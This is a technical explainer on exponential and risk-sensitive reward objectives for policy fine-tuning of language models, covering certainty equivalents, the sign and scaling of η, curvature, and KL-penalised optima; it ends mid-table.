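# Exponential reward objectives, log E[exp(ηr)], in policy fine-tuning

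## Expected reward and the exponential alternative

Exponential reward objectives are a family of training targets for language models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, receives a score for each and learns to produce more like those that scored well. Training usually maximizes the average score. An exponential objective replaces that average with log E[exp(ηr)], where r is the score of a response, E is an average over the model's responses and η is a number the developer picks. A positive η gives the most weight to the best responses, and a negative η gives the most weight to the worst. Economists and control engineers studied the formula decades ago. Language-model researchers took it up in 2025, mainly to train models to solve hard problems when they have many attempts.

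### Training on the average

A language model responds to a prompt by randomly sampling one piece of text at a time from probabilities it computes, so one prompt can yield many different responses. The policy π is the model's probability distribution over responses, where π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x. The reward r(x, y) is a number that scores the whole response. It may come from a program that checks an answer or runs tests, or from a reward model, a second network that predicts human preferences.

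In textbook reinforcement learning, an agent takes a sequence of actions, each of which changes the situation it faces next. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that the usual language-model setup has only one step, in which the model receives a prompt from a dataset, writes one response and gets one reward. The standard objective is then the expected reward, E[r(x, y)], averaged over prompts x and the policy's responses y. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward on a single prompt is the pass rate p.

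To raise the expected reward, training follows the policy gradient:

∇E[r] = E[(r − b) ∇log π(y|x)]

Moving the model's parameters along ∇log π(y|x) makes response y more probable. The response's advantage, r − b, sets how far to move and whether to move along this direction or against it. The baseline b can be any number that does not depend on the response. Because probabilities sum to one, ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's own responses, so subtracting b leaves the average gradient unchanged. A good baseline reduces noise in the gradient estimate. With b near the average reward, responses better than average become more likely and the rest less likely.

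Where should the baseline come from? The older method PPO (proximal policy optimization) trained an extra network to predict it, often about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimization or GRPO: sample a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 of them in that work, and use the group's mean reward. The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which causes trouble on very easy and very hard prompts. There nearly all the rewards agree, the standard deviation is tiny, and, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, dividing by it can make the gradients unstable. If one response in 64 is correct, its advantage is 0.98 before the division and 7.9 after it. A variant named Dr. GRPO drops the division and keeps only the mean-centred advantage:

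A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_N)/N

In a group of four with one correct response, that response gets an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others −0.25. This is the version to hold against the exponential objective, because it estimates the gradient of plain expected reward. (Since each response counts in its own baseline, the estimate comes out too small by a factor of (N − 1)/N, which a larger learning rate can absorb.)

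Most recipes also penalise drift from a reference policy π_ref, a fixed earlier copy of the model, because fine-tuning starts from a capable model and the reward is often only a proxy for what developers want. The measure of drift is the KL divergence, the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the current policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the current one moves probability onto responses that were rare under the reference. The full objective is E[r] − β·KL, where a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference but limits how much it can change to increase reward. *DeepSeekMath* reports a β of 0.04.

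Developers often let a model try a problem several times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct, which for a single prompt with pass rate p equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time in one attempt will solve it about 48% of the time in 32 attempts, provided something can pick out the correct response.

### The log-moment-generating function and the certainty equivalent

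Two closely related quantities carry the exponential idea. The first is the log-moment-generating function,

K(η) = log E[exp(ηr)]

and the second is the certainty equivalent,

C(η) = K(η)/η

For a given prompt, the average is over the policy's responses to that prompt, and η is the risk parameter. C(η) has the same units as the reward. It is the guaranteed reward that would score the same under the objective as the policy's random reward. If r is always equal to a constant c, then C(η) = c.

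The group of four responses with rewards 0, 0, 0 and 1 has an average reward of 0.25. At η = 4, the three wrong responses contribute exp(0) = 1 each and the correct one contributes exp(4), about 54.6, which is 95% of the total. The average of the four contributions is 14.4, its logarithm is 2.67, and dividing by 4 gives a certainty equivalent of 0.67. At η = −4, the correct response contributes exp(−4), about 0.02, so the three wrong responses supply almost all of the total and the certainty equivalent drops to 0.07. Each extra unit of reward multiplies a response's contribution by exp(η), which is above 1 for a positive η and below 1 for a negative one. Taking the logarithm and dividing by η returns the result to the scale of the rewards.

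C(η) approaches the expected reward as η approaches 0, the maximum reward as η goes to infinity, and the minimum reward as η goes to negative infinity. For every η, C(η) rises when any reward rises, at a rate that depends on η.

Adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to C(η), so it does not change the ranking of policies. Doubling every reward affects the ranking in the same way as doubling η. The effect of a given η therefore depends on the scale of the rewards, and a value that worked with rewards between 0 and 1 will behave very differently with rewards up to 100.

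### From economics to control

The certainty equivalent comes from the economics of risk. Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, related a person's utility for money to the premium they would pay to escape a gamble; Kenneth Arrow developed the same measure in work of 1965. Toda (2017), in *Risk Aversion*, sets up the calculation. Someone with wealth w and utility function u faces a small gamble ε that is fair on average, and would give up an amount a to be rid of it. They are indifferent when E[u(w + ε)] = u(w − a). Expanding both sides for a small gamble gives

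a ≈ ½ · (−u″(w)/u′(w)) · Var[ε]

The ratio −u″/u′ measures local risk aversion. Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970) already took this measure as given in *Another Type of Risk Aversion*.

This ratio generally changes with wealth. If it is constant, the logarithm of u′ is linear in wealth, so u must be exponential, or linear when the ratio is zero. With the risk parameter η, the ratio equals −η, so a negative η means a positive risk premium. Substituting this into the formula gives C(η) ≈ E[r] + (η/2)·Var[r] for small η, which is the average reward plus a bonus for variance when η is positive, or minus a penalty when η is negative. For the group of four at η = 1, the approximation gives 0.34, and the exact value is 0.36.

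Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, extended the idea to sequential decisions. In a Markov decision process, a decision-maker picks an action in each state and collects rewards as the system moves between states. Howard and Matheson maximised the certainty equivalent of these rewards, assuming constant risk sensitivity. They gave one procedure that works backwards through a process of finite length, and another, for processes that run forever, that takes a decision rule that stays the same over time and improves it until it is the best one.

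A year later Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, studied how to control a linear system under random disturbances when the criterion is the expected exponential of a quadratic cost. Without the exponential, the best controller is the same as if there were no noise. Jacobson found that with the exponential the best controller is still linear but depends on the covariance of the noise. The same controllers solve two deterministic games, in which the disturbance is chosen to lower the cost in the risk-seeking case and to raise it in the risk-averse case. This link is one reason engineers came to associate the risk-averse form with robustness.

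All this assumed a known model of the system. Reinforcement learning has to work from samples, and in 2002 Oliver Mihatsch and Ralph Neuneier argued that the exponential criterion offered no obvious way to do so. They transformed the temporal differences (the gap at each step between the value a learner predicted and what it then observed) rather than the total reward. Their algorithms kept important features of exponential utility and converged with probability one, but they do not maximise C(η), so they are as much an alternative to the exponential objective as a step towards it. The difficulty was not absolute, however, since *Q-learning for risk-sensitive control* (2002) gave a convergent sampling method for risk-sensitive control of finite Markov chains.

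Policy-gradient methods later made the direct approach practical. *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search* (Nass, Belousov and Peters, 2019) and *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (Noorani, Mavridis and Baras, 2022) both apply C(η) to the total reward of an episode. The second paper also gives the expansion in terms of variance.

### The forms in language-model training

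In September 2025, *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang et al., 2025) brought the exponential objective to language models with RS-GRPO. This is a version of GRPO whose training objective is the certainty equivalent C(η) with a positive η, computed for each prompt and then averaged over prompts. In January 2026, *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) presented TTT-Discover, which continues to train a model while it works on a single scientific problem. Its objective is K(η), which omits the division by η. *CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao et al., 2026) uses C(η) only in its theory, as a family that connects several existing methods, and credits it to Howard and Matheson.

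The symbols clash badly enough to need a table.

| Work | Quantity | Its symbol for η |
|---|---|---|
| Nass and colleagues | C | −γ (opposite sign) |
| Noorani and colleagues | C | β |
| Jiang and colleagues (RS-GRPO) | C | β |
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues (TTT-Discover) | K | β; η is the learning rate |
| Sun and colleagues | C | η |

For one prompt and a fixed positive η, the same policy maximises both K and C, since K is η times C. The factor still matters in practice, because the gradient of K is η times that of C and the same learning rate therefore gives a different step. It also changes the effect of a KL penalty. Maximising K − β·KL is the same as maximising C − (β/η)·KL, so at η = 5 a given β constrains the policy only a fifth as strongly under K as under C. TTT-Discover chooses η separately for each solution that the model starts from, so the factor varies within one training run.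 As η goes to 0, C approaches expected reward, while K and its gradient vanish. For a negative η, K falls as C rises, so a developer who wants a high certainty equivalent has to minimise K.

### Three reasons to leave the average

Papers that use the exponential objective want different things from it, and evidence that it serves one purpose says little about the others.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues want one excellent answer. They define a discovery as a solution whose reward beats the best known one. The trained policy will not be deployed, so its average performance can be very poor as long as it sets a new record once. In their example, the record running time for a piece of GPU code is 2,000 microseconds. Reducing it to 1,900 might take a breakthrough but would raise the reward, defined as the inverse of the running time, by only about 5%. Expected reward therefore gives the breakthrough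 little extra weight, and a policy trained on it can end up producing safe, decent solutions. In this setting, the rewards are continuous, there is a single problem, and the useful spread in reward is at the very top.

The goal may instead be to solve more problems under repeated sampling. In this setting, the model will be used on many prompts, the reward is usually just right or wrong, and success is measured by pass@k. Suppose one policy always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another policy solves each half the time. Both have an expected reward of 0.5, but with 32 attempts per problem, the first policy still solves only one problem and the second almost surely solves both.

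Some evidence suggests that ordinary training favours the first kind of policy. *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of the model's most common answer but not pass@k, and attributed this to training having promoted correct responses already within the model's reach. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, GRPO raised the average pass@1 of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, from 12.5% to 16.1% over five mathematics benchmarks, while pass@64 fell from 33.8% to 32.6%. For the larger Qwen3-4B-Base, pass@64 rose on the AIME 2025 competition problems but fell on those of HMMT February 2025. The narrowing therefore occurs in some runs but is not universal. Jiang and colleagues attribute it to the pretrained policy, which is sharply peaked at a few kinds of solution, so that average-reward training tends to converge to the nearest peak.

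Instead of using the exponential objective, a developer can train pass@k directly for the same purpose, or maximise the average logarithm of the pass rate p, as MaxRL does. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) classifies such objectives by which moments of the failure probability 1 − p they use, where the k-th moment is the average of (1 − p)^k over prompts. Expected reward uses the first moment, pass@k uses only the k-th, and MaxRL uses a weighted mixture. Sun and colleagues argue that no objective of this sort is best in general, because the choice depends on the designer's attitude to risk.

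Avoiding rare bad outputs calls for a negative η. This is the older use in reinforcement learning, and Jiang and colleagues cite financial trading, energy storage and robotics as its early domains. Suppose a policy earns a reward of 1 on 99% of its responses and −5 on the remaining 1%. Its expected reward is 0.94, close to the maximum of 1. At η = −2, its certainty equivalent is about −2.7, because the bad responses account for nearly all of the exponential average. Whether that penalty is appropriate depends on how bad a −5 response is and on whether the training sample contains one. A group of 64 responses has a 53% chance of containing none.

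## How the sign and size of η set monotonicity and curvature

K(η) and C(η) depend on the risk parameter η, on the rewards, and on the probabilities that the policy gives to its responses. A claim such as "the objective is concave" means little until it names one of these, because the answer differs between them and often flips with the sign of η. (A function is convex if its value halfway between two points is never above the average of its values at those points, and concave if it is never below. A straight line is both.)

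Take two policies for the same prompt. The steady policy always earns a reward of 0.6. The other is a fair coin: half of its responses earn 0 and half earn 1. The steady policy has C = 0.6 at every η, while the coin has

C(η) = (1/η) · log[(1 + exp(η))/2]

| η | Steady policy's K | Coin's K | Coin's C | Coin's mean + η·variance/2 | Higher C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.20 | −0.57 | 0.28 | 0.25 | steady |
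| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | steady |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.625 | coin |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.43 | 0.72 | 0.75 | coin |

### Changing η

Differentiating K with respect to η gives

K′(η) = E[r·exp(ηr)] / E[exp(ηr)]

K′(η) is the mean reward under the tilted distribution, which is formed by multiplying each response's probability by exp(ηr) and rescaling the results to sum to one. The tilted coin comes up 1 with probability 0.88 at η = 2 and 0.12 at η = −2. Differentiating again shows that K″(η) is the variance of the reward under the tilted distribution. A variance cannot be negative, so K is convex in η. At η = 0 there is no tilt, so K′(0) is the ordinary mean and K″(0) is the ordinary variance.

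Because K(0) = log 1 = 0, C(η) = K(η)/η is the slope of the line from the origin to the point (η, K(η)). K is convex, so this slope never decreases as η increases, and it strictly increases if the reward varies at all. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020), which applies the same formula to losses, gives an algebraic version of the argument. The quantity η²·C′(η) equals ηK′(η) − K(η), which is zero at η = 0 and has derivative ηK″(η). The quantity therefore falls until η reaches zero and rises afterwards, so it is never negative. *The Relative Entropy of Expectation and Price* (2025) derives the result from the classical power mean inequality.

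Since the coin's C strictly increases with η and the steady policy's is constant, the two cross exactly once, near η = 0.82. Below that value the steady policy is better, even when η is positive. At η = 0.5, for example, the coin's C is 0.56, above its mean but below the steady policy's 0.6. If both policies had random rewards, their curves could cross several times. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, show that with finitely many states and actions the best policy changes at only finitely many values of η. This is because finite sums of exponentials are so smooth that two different ones can agree at only finitely many points in a bounded range.

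How far C sits from the mean has an exact formula. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, derive an identity that for rewards reads

C(η) = E[r] + (1/η) · KL(policy ‖ tilted distribution)

C equals the mean reward plus the KL divergence divided by η. Since the divergence is never negative, C is at least the mean when η is positive and at most the mean when η is negative. For the coin at η = 2, the mean is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.43, so C is 0.5 + 0.43/2 ≈ 0.72.

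For the limits, let r_max be the highest reward the policy can earn and P_max the probability of earning it. The average of exp(ηr) is at least P_max·exp(η·r_max), from the best responses alone, and at most exp(η·r_max). Taking logarithms and dividing by a positive η gives

r_max − log(1/P_max)/η ≤ C(η) ≤ r_max

As η grows, the gap closes and C tends to the maximum reward. The same argument with the lowest reward shows that C tends to the minimum as η goes to negative infinity. The inequality also shows how large η must be for C to be close to the maximum. For the coin, C is at least 0.93 when η = 10. If only one response in a thousand earns a 1 and the rest earn 0, C does not reach 0.9 until η is about 69.

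As η → ∞, C approaches r_max for every policy that can produce a best response, however rarely, so the limit cannot rank these policies. At a large finite η, they still differ in the term log(1/P_max)/η. Multiplying by η stops this term from vanishing and leaves the log probability of a best response. Sun and colleagues prove the matching result for gradients when rewards are binary (right or wrong). As η grows, η times the gradient of C approaches the gradient of the MaxRL objective, which is the average log pass rate.

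Marthe and colleagues also bound how quickly C can move. The tilted mean never exceeds r_max, so going from η to 2η adds at most η·r_max to K. Dividing by 2η gives, for a positive η,

C(2η) ≤ [C(η) + r_max]/2

Doubling η thus closes at most half of the gap between C and the maximum reward. For the coin, doubling η from 1 to 2 closes about a quarter of the gap. This is a reason to compare values of η by their ratios, because adding 1 to η can have a large effect at η = 1 but at most a small one at η = 50.

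Near zero, the derivatives of K give a Taylor series:

C(η) = E[r] + (η/2)·Var[r] + (η²/6)·E[(r − E[r])³] + …

The first two terms are the mean and the variance bonus or penalty from Pratt's approximation. The third measures skew, which is positive when a few rewards lie far above the rest. Because this term contains η², positive skew raises C whether η is positive or negative. The coin is symmetric and has no skew, which is partly why the two-term approximation is so accurate in the table. The approximation breaks down when η is far from zero. At η = 10, it gives the coin a value of 1.75, well above the maximum possible reward, while the true value is 0.93.

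For a Gaussian reward with mean m and variance v, the two-term formula is exact. Tilting a Gaussian moves its mean to m + ηv and leaves its variance alone, so K″ equals v at every η and all the later terms vanish. C is then m + ηv/2, which grows without limit as η does, as it should for a reward that has no maximum. (For rewards with heavier tails than a Gaussian, E[exp(ηr)] can be infinite.)

The mean-plus-variance approximation holds for each fixed policy, but that may not be enough for training, because the policy that training finds depends on η. *Restricted Entropic and Quadratic Hedging in the Small-Risk-Aversion Limit* (2026) raises this problem for financial hedging and proves, under conditions on the payoffs, that the error is at most η² times a constant that is the same for all permitted strategies. For rewards between 0 and 1, the third-moment term E[(r − E[r])³] is at most about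 0.096 in size for any policy, so the approximation is off by at most about 0.016·η². That is negligible at η = 1, but the bound is 0.4 at η = 5, where a developer who relies on mean plus variance may be badly wrong.

### Raising the rewards

Now hold η and the policy fixed, and raise the reward of a single response y slightly. C changes at the rate

∂C/∂r(y) = π(y)·exp(η·r(y)) / E[exp(ηr)]

which is the probability of y under the tilted distribution. These rates are never negative, and over all responses they add up to one. C therefore rises with the rewards at every η, positive or negative, and η decides only how the sensitivity is shared out. At η = 2, the coin's good responses have 88% of it. At η = −2, they have 12%, and the bad responses have the rest.

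K changes at η times this rate, so when η is negative, K falls as rewards rise. In the table, at η = −2, K is −1.20 for the steady policy and −0.57 for the coin, so maximising K selects the coin even though the steady policy has the higher C. A policy that always earns 0 has an even higher K, 0. A developer who takes code written to maximise log E[exp(ηr)] and makes η negative, hoping for a cautious model, will train the model to earn low rewards.

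When η is negative, maximising log E[exp(ηr)] favours lower rewards. Dividing by η corrects this by reversing the ranking. Marthe and colleagues instead maximise E[exp(ηr)] multiplied by the sign of η. In *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026) keep a parameter θ positive and minimise the average of exp(−θ × total reward). On a single prompt, these alternatives work as well as (1/η) log E[exp(ηr)]. Over many prompts they are no longer equivalent to it, because averaging the exponentials across prompts without first taking the logarithm for each one changes how much each prompt counts.

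The literature makes sign errors easy. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) puts a minus sign in front of its parameter, so that positive values are risk-averse. Work on finance and insurance often keeps the plus sign but applies the formula to losses, which again makes positive values risk-averse. One identity translates between them. Writing C_η[r] for the certainty equivalent of the reward r at risk parameter η,

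C_η[−r] = −C_{−η}[r]

Minimising the certainty equivalent of a loss at parameter 2 is the same as maximising the certainty equivalent of the corresponding reward at η = −2.

### Shifting and scaling the rewards

For any constant c and any positive number a,

C_η[r + c] = C_η[r] + c

C_η[a·r] = a · C_{aη}[r]

*Dynamic Programming* (2024) sets the first rule as an exercise. Adding c to every reward multiplies every exp(ηr) by exp(ηc). This factor comes out of the average, the logarithm turns it into an added ηc, and dividing by η leaves c. Since c does not depend on the policy, the gradient does not change, and neither does the gradient of K.

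The cancellation is also exact in a finite group of samples. In RS-GRPO, Jiang and colleagues divide each response's exp(ηr) by the group's average of exp(ηr), and adding a constant c to every reward multiplies both by exp(ηc). The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Programmers can therefore avoid numerical overflow by subtracting the group's highest reward before exponentiating when η is positive, or the lowest when it is negative. A bonus given to only some responses does not cancel, because it changes their rewards relative to the others.

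*RASR* (Hau, Petrik and colleagues, 2022) states the scaling rule as a theorem for the risk-averse case. The rule holds because η and r enter the exponential only as a product. A team that changes its grader's scale from 0–1 to 0–100 must therefore cut η from 2 to 0.02, and even then the gradient is 100 times larger.

An example from Thoppe and colleagues shows that even a small η can have a large effect. An agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or take an action that earns 1 but has a 1% chance of leading to a permanent state worth −100. On average the risky action is slightly better, with a long-run value of 0.917 against 0.826. At a risk parameter equivalent to η = −0.1, the risky action is worth −47.6 and the safe one 0. Multiplying −100 by this η gives an exponent of 10, so the bad outcome gets a factor of about 22,000, which outweighs its 1% probability.

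Normalising rewards can unintentionally change the effective η. If a developer divides right-or-wrong rewards by the group's standard deviation, as the original GRPO does with advantages, and then exponentiates them, the effective η is η divided by that standard deviation. With η = 2, the effective η is 4 for a prompt on which half the responses are correct, and about 16 for one with a single correct response in 64. Jiang and colleagues omit the division.

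### Mixing rewards and mixing policies

With the policy and η fixed, consider K as a function of the reward values. Move in a straight line from one reward function to another, and the second derivative of K along the line is η² times a variance, much as it was when η itself moved. K is therefore convex in the rewards, for every η. With the rewards fixed instead, consider K as a function of the policy's probabilities. The average

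E[exp(ηr)] = Σ π(y)·exp(η·r(y))

is linear in the probabilities π(y), and the logarithm of a positive linear function is concave. So K is concave in the probabilities, again for every η. Dividing by a positive η preserves both properties, and dividing by a negative η reverses both.

| What varies | K, any η | C, η > 0 | C, η < 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| η | convex | never decreases | never decreases |
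| Reward values | convex | convex | concave |
| Policy's probabilities | concave | concave | convex |

At η = 2, the objective is therefore both risk-seeking and concave in the probabilities. This is consistent with the economic result that concave utility means risk aversion, because that result treats utility as a function of the amount received. The two kinds of concavity concern different kinds of mixing, which Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten (2026) distinguish in *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents*. An outcome mixture averages two amounts in every case that can arise, while a probabilistic mixture picks one of them at random.

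Suppose a policy writes two responses with equal probability, and two graders disagree about which is right. Each grader gives 1 to the response it prefers and 0 to the other, so under either grader alone the reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and C is 0.72 at η = 2. Averaging the graders' rewards gives both responses 0.5, which lowers C to 0.5 because C is convex in the rewards at this η. At η = −2, the same averaging raises C from 0.28 to 0.5.

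Suppose there is one grader and two policies, one that always earns 0 and one that always earns 1. Their certainty equivalents average 0.5. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them for each response gives a new policy. At η = 2, its C is 0.72, above the average, because C is concave in the probabilities. At η = −2, its C is 0.28, below the average, because C is convex in the probabilities.

Both effects come from how the objective weights spread. Averaging rewards tends to remove spread, and choosing at random between policies tends to create it. When η is positive, spread raises C, so averaging lowers C and randomizing raises it. *Probabilistic risk aversion for generalized rank-dependent functions* (2022) illustrates the same conflict with variance, which is convex in outcomes and concave in probability mixtures. The mean is linear under both kinds of mixing, so for small η the curvature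 of C comes from its variance term, whose coefficient has the same sign as η.

There is another way to see the concavity. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, point out that the minimum of a set of functions that are linear in the probabilities is always concave. Blier-Wong and colleagues give a form of the exponential risk measure to which this applies. For a positive η,

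C(η) = min over m of { m + E[(exp(η(r − m)) − 1)/η] }

and the minimum is at m = C(η). Once m is fixed, the expression in braces is a plain average over responses and so is linear in their probabilities. For a negative η the minimum becomes a maximum, and C is convex. This form has a practical use in the risk-averse case, where a developer can maximise over the policy and m together and estimate the expression by simple averaging, with no logarithm outside the average.

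For a single prompt, ranking policies by C is the same as ranking them by E[exp(ηr)], with the order reversed if η is negative. Because E[exp(ηr)] is linear in the policy's probabilities, shifting probability from a worse response to a better one always raises C, and every local maximum of C is global, even where C is convex. A KL penalty complicates this. KL divergence is convex in the policy's probabilities, so subtracting β·KL adds a concave term. If η is positive, C is also concave, so the total is concave. If η is negative, C is convex, and the total is guaranteed to be concave only if β is large enough.

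Linearity also means that if one policy ranks above another, it still does after a developer mixes each of them half and half with the same third policy. Blier-Wong and colleagues show that, in the family of risk measures they study, this property and monotonicity together single out the exponential form. They also show that the plain average is the only member of the family that has both this property and values that scale in proportion to the rewards. The exponential objective keeps rankings consistent under mixing, so its η has to depend on the units of the reward. Expected Shortfall, which averages only the worst outcomes, scales in proportion to the rewards, but its rankings can change under mixing.

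### From probabilities to network weights

Training adjusts a network's weights, and the probabilities follow from them through a complicated function. Concavity in the probabilities does not survive this step, even for the smallest possible model. Let a policy choose between a wrong response and a right one, with a single parameter θ and a pass rate of p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). Expected reward equals p, which is a straight line as a function of p but an S-shaped curve as a function of θ. For other values of η,

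C = [log(1 + exp(θ + η)) − log(1 + exp(θ))]/η

This curve is also S-shaped. It is convex below θ = −η/2, concave above, and steepest at that point, which corresponds to a pass rate of 50% at η = 0, 27% at η = 2 and 73% at η = −2. A positive η therefore moves the steepest part of the curve towards prompts that the model usually fails, but the curve is still nearly flat at very low pass rates. At a pass rate of 0.1%, the slope is 0.001 for expected reward and about 0.003 for C at η = 2.

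Jiang and colleagues demonstrate the problem on a task with 100 possible actions, each with a fixed reward. The best action earns 1.0, and the policy starts out concentrated around another action that earns 0.6. Expected reward is linear in the 100 probabilities, so moving probability to the best action improves it from any starting point. Yet training with η = 0, or with a positive η below 4, settled at 0.6, while training with η of 4 or more reached 1.0. The policy has one parameter per action, and each parameter's update is proportional to its action's current probability, so the parameter for an action the policy almost never takes barely changes. A larger η helped by giving the best action a much larger advantage, not by making the problem concave.

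Li and colleagues prove a convexity result in a model's parameters, but for minimising a certainty equivalent of losses over a fixed dataset. They show that if each example's loss is strongly convex, so is the whole objective for any positive tilt, which corresponds to a negative η on rewards. Their result therefore covers the risk-averse case, whereas the risk-seeking case is the one that is concave in a policy's probabilities. The result does not carry over to policy fine-tuning, because the model generates its own data and the probabilities in the average change with every update. Neural networks also violate the strong-convexity assumption, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Even where the assumption holds, they find that the objective's largest curvature grows in proportion to the tilt once the tilt is large, so gradient descent needs smaller steps.

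## When the objective changes which policy is best

Changing η changes the score of almost every policy, but it often leaves the best policy the same. Suppose each response to a prompt has a fixed reward and the policy can be any probability distribution over responses. Whatever η is, C(η) cannot exceed the highest available reward, r_max, and it reaches r_max only if the policy always gives a best response. The same policies maximise expected reward, so a developer who could find the true optimum would gain nothing by tuning η.

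The same policy can be best at every η even though the steady policy and the coin swap ranks near η = 0.82. If the coin's good and bad responses are different texts, a third policy could produce only the good ones, get a reward of 1 every time, and beat both at every η.

With a single prompt and rewards of 0 or 1, even imperfect policies keep their order. If the pass rate is p,

C(η) = log[1 + p·(exp(η) − 1)]/η

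which rises with p at every η. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, describe a wider family to which this belongs. They show that several training methods maximise the average over prompts of some increasing function h(p). The function is p itself for the plain policy gradient, close to log p for rejection sampling (training only on the correct responses), and close to the arcsine of √p for the original GRPO. C(η) supplies one more h for each η. With one question, every h defines the same problem. With many questions and a flexible enough policy, the optimum under every h is to answer all of them correctly.

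### Shared parameters and unfinished training

In practice, one network serves all the prompts, and improving it on one can make it worse on another. Suppose training can reach only two policies. The specialist always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while the generalist solves each 45% of the time. The specialist has the higher expected reward, 0.5 to 0.45. At η = 2, the generalist has the higher average C over the two prompts, 0.68 to 0.5, because raising a pass rate from 0 to 45% adds 0.68 to a prompt's C and raising it from 45% to 100% adds only 0.32. At η = −2, the first step adds 0.25 and the second 0.75, so the specialist has the higher average C, 0.5 to 0.25.

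Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h to plain p, and warn that the practical effect of changing h is hard to predict when there are many questions. Someone who wants a high pass@32 has a reason to choose an h that favours the generalist. But the example assumes that the prompts conflict. If a large model has the capacity to solve both, the choice of h affects only how training reaches that solution.

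The choice of η may matter a good deal for which policy training reaches, even when it doesn't change which policy is best. In the 100-action task of Jiang and colleagues, every η has the same best action, but the runs with small η stopped at a worse one. No η can help if a model never produces a correct answer, because training on its own right-or-wrong rewards then gives it nothing to learn from.

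### Rewards that stay random

The same response can also receive different rewards. A program's running time differs from one run to the next, and a language model used as a grader may give the same essay different scores.

Suppose one response always earns 0.6, while another earns 0 or 1 with equal probability each time the grader scores it. The policy can choose the second response but not its score. The average of exp(ηr) is still linear in the policy's probabilities, so the best policy always gives the response with the highest certainty equivalent. This is the response with the fixed score when η is below 0.82 and the one with the random score when η is above it. So η changes which policy is best, even with one prompt and no restriction on the policy.

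Control theory has the same division. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, note that risk-neutral and risk-sensitive control coincide for a deterministic system without regularisation, but not for a random system.

### Where the logarithm goes

With several prompts, a developer can take the logarithm for each prompt and then average, or pool all the responses and take one logarithm at the end:

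averaged form: E_x[ (1/η)·log E_y[exp(ηr)] ]

pooled form: (1/η)·log E_x E_y[exp(ηr)]

Here E_x is the average over prompts and E_y the average over the policy's responses to a prompt. If rewards are 0 or 1, the pooled form equals

log[1 + p̄·(exp(η) − 1)]/η

where p̄ is the average pass rate. This rises with p̄ at every η, so the pooled form ranks policies exactly as expected reward does.

| Objective at η = 2 | Specialist | Generalist |
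|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Averaged form | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Pooled form | 0.72 | 0.68 |

The pooled form applies the certainty equivalent twice, first to the rewards for each prompt's responses and then to the resulting values across prompts. At a positive η, the first step favours spreading successes over many prompts, and the second favours concentrating them on a few. With 0/1 rewards, the two effects cancel exactly.

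The same distinction separates MaxRL from ordinary training. *ANCORA* (2026) contrasts the average pass rate, E[p], with MaxRL's E[log p]. Using log E[p] instead would rank policies the same way as E[p].

With graded rewards, the pooled form differs from expected reward, but often in an unwelcome way. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 on one prompt and from 10 to 11 on another. At η = 2, the exponentials on the second prompt are larger by a factor of exp(20), about 500 million, so the first prompt has almost no effect on training. In the averaged form, the extra 10 only adds a constant to the objective, which doesn't affect training.

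Jiang et al. and Yuksekgonul et al. both use the averaged form, so they divide each exp(ηr) by its own group's average. Dividing by the average for the whole batch would give the pooled form. That change might give a steadier denominator, but on right-or-wrong tasks it amounts to training on expected reward again, apart from a scale factor common to all prompts.

### A KL penalty outside the logarithm

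The usual penalised objective is E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref). *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to work on optimal control by Kappen and Todorov in the mid-2000s, which Ziegler and colleagues brought to language models in 2019. *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the best policy. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to one, makes r(y) − β·log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] the same for every response. Therefore

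π(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / E_ref[exp(r/β)]

where E_ref is an average over the reference policy's responses. The logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y) rises in a straight line with the reward.

Now replace E[r] with C(η) and leave the penalty where it is. In the derivative, exp(ηr(y))/(ηZ) takes the place of r(y), with Z = E_π[exp(ηr)]. The optimum satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp( exp(ηr(y)) / (βηZ) )

The log-ratio now rises linearly with the exponential weight, exp(ηr)/Z, and so exponentially with the reward. This equation does not give the policy directly, because Z depends on the policy. For positive η, the objective is strictly concave in the probabilities, so the optimum is the only policy that satisfies the equation. For negative η, the optimum still satisfies it, but other policies may too.

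Yuksekgonul and colleagues put their penalty in this position by subtracting a multiple of the log-ratio from each response's advantage. They add the penalty to K rather than C, so the inner fraction becomes exp(ηr)/(βZ).

With 0/1 rewards, the equation is easy to solve numerically. These are the best pass rates on a single prompt for β = 0.5:

| Reference pass rate | η = −2 | Expected reward | η = 2 |
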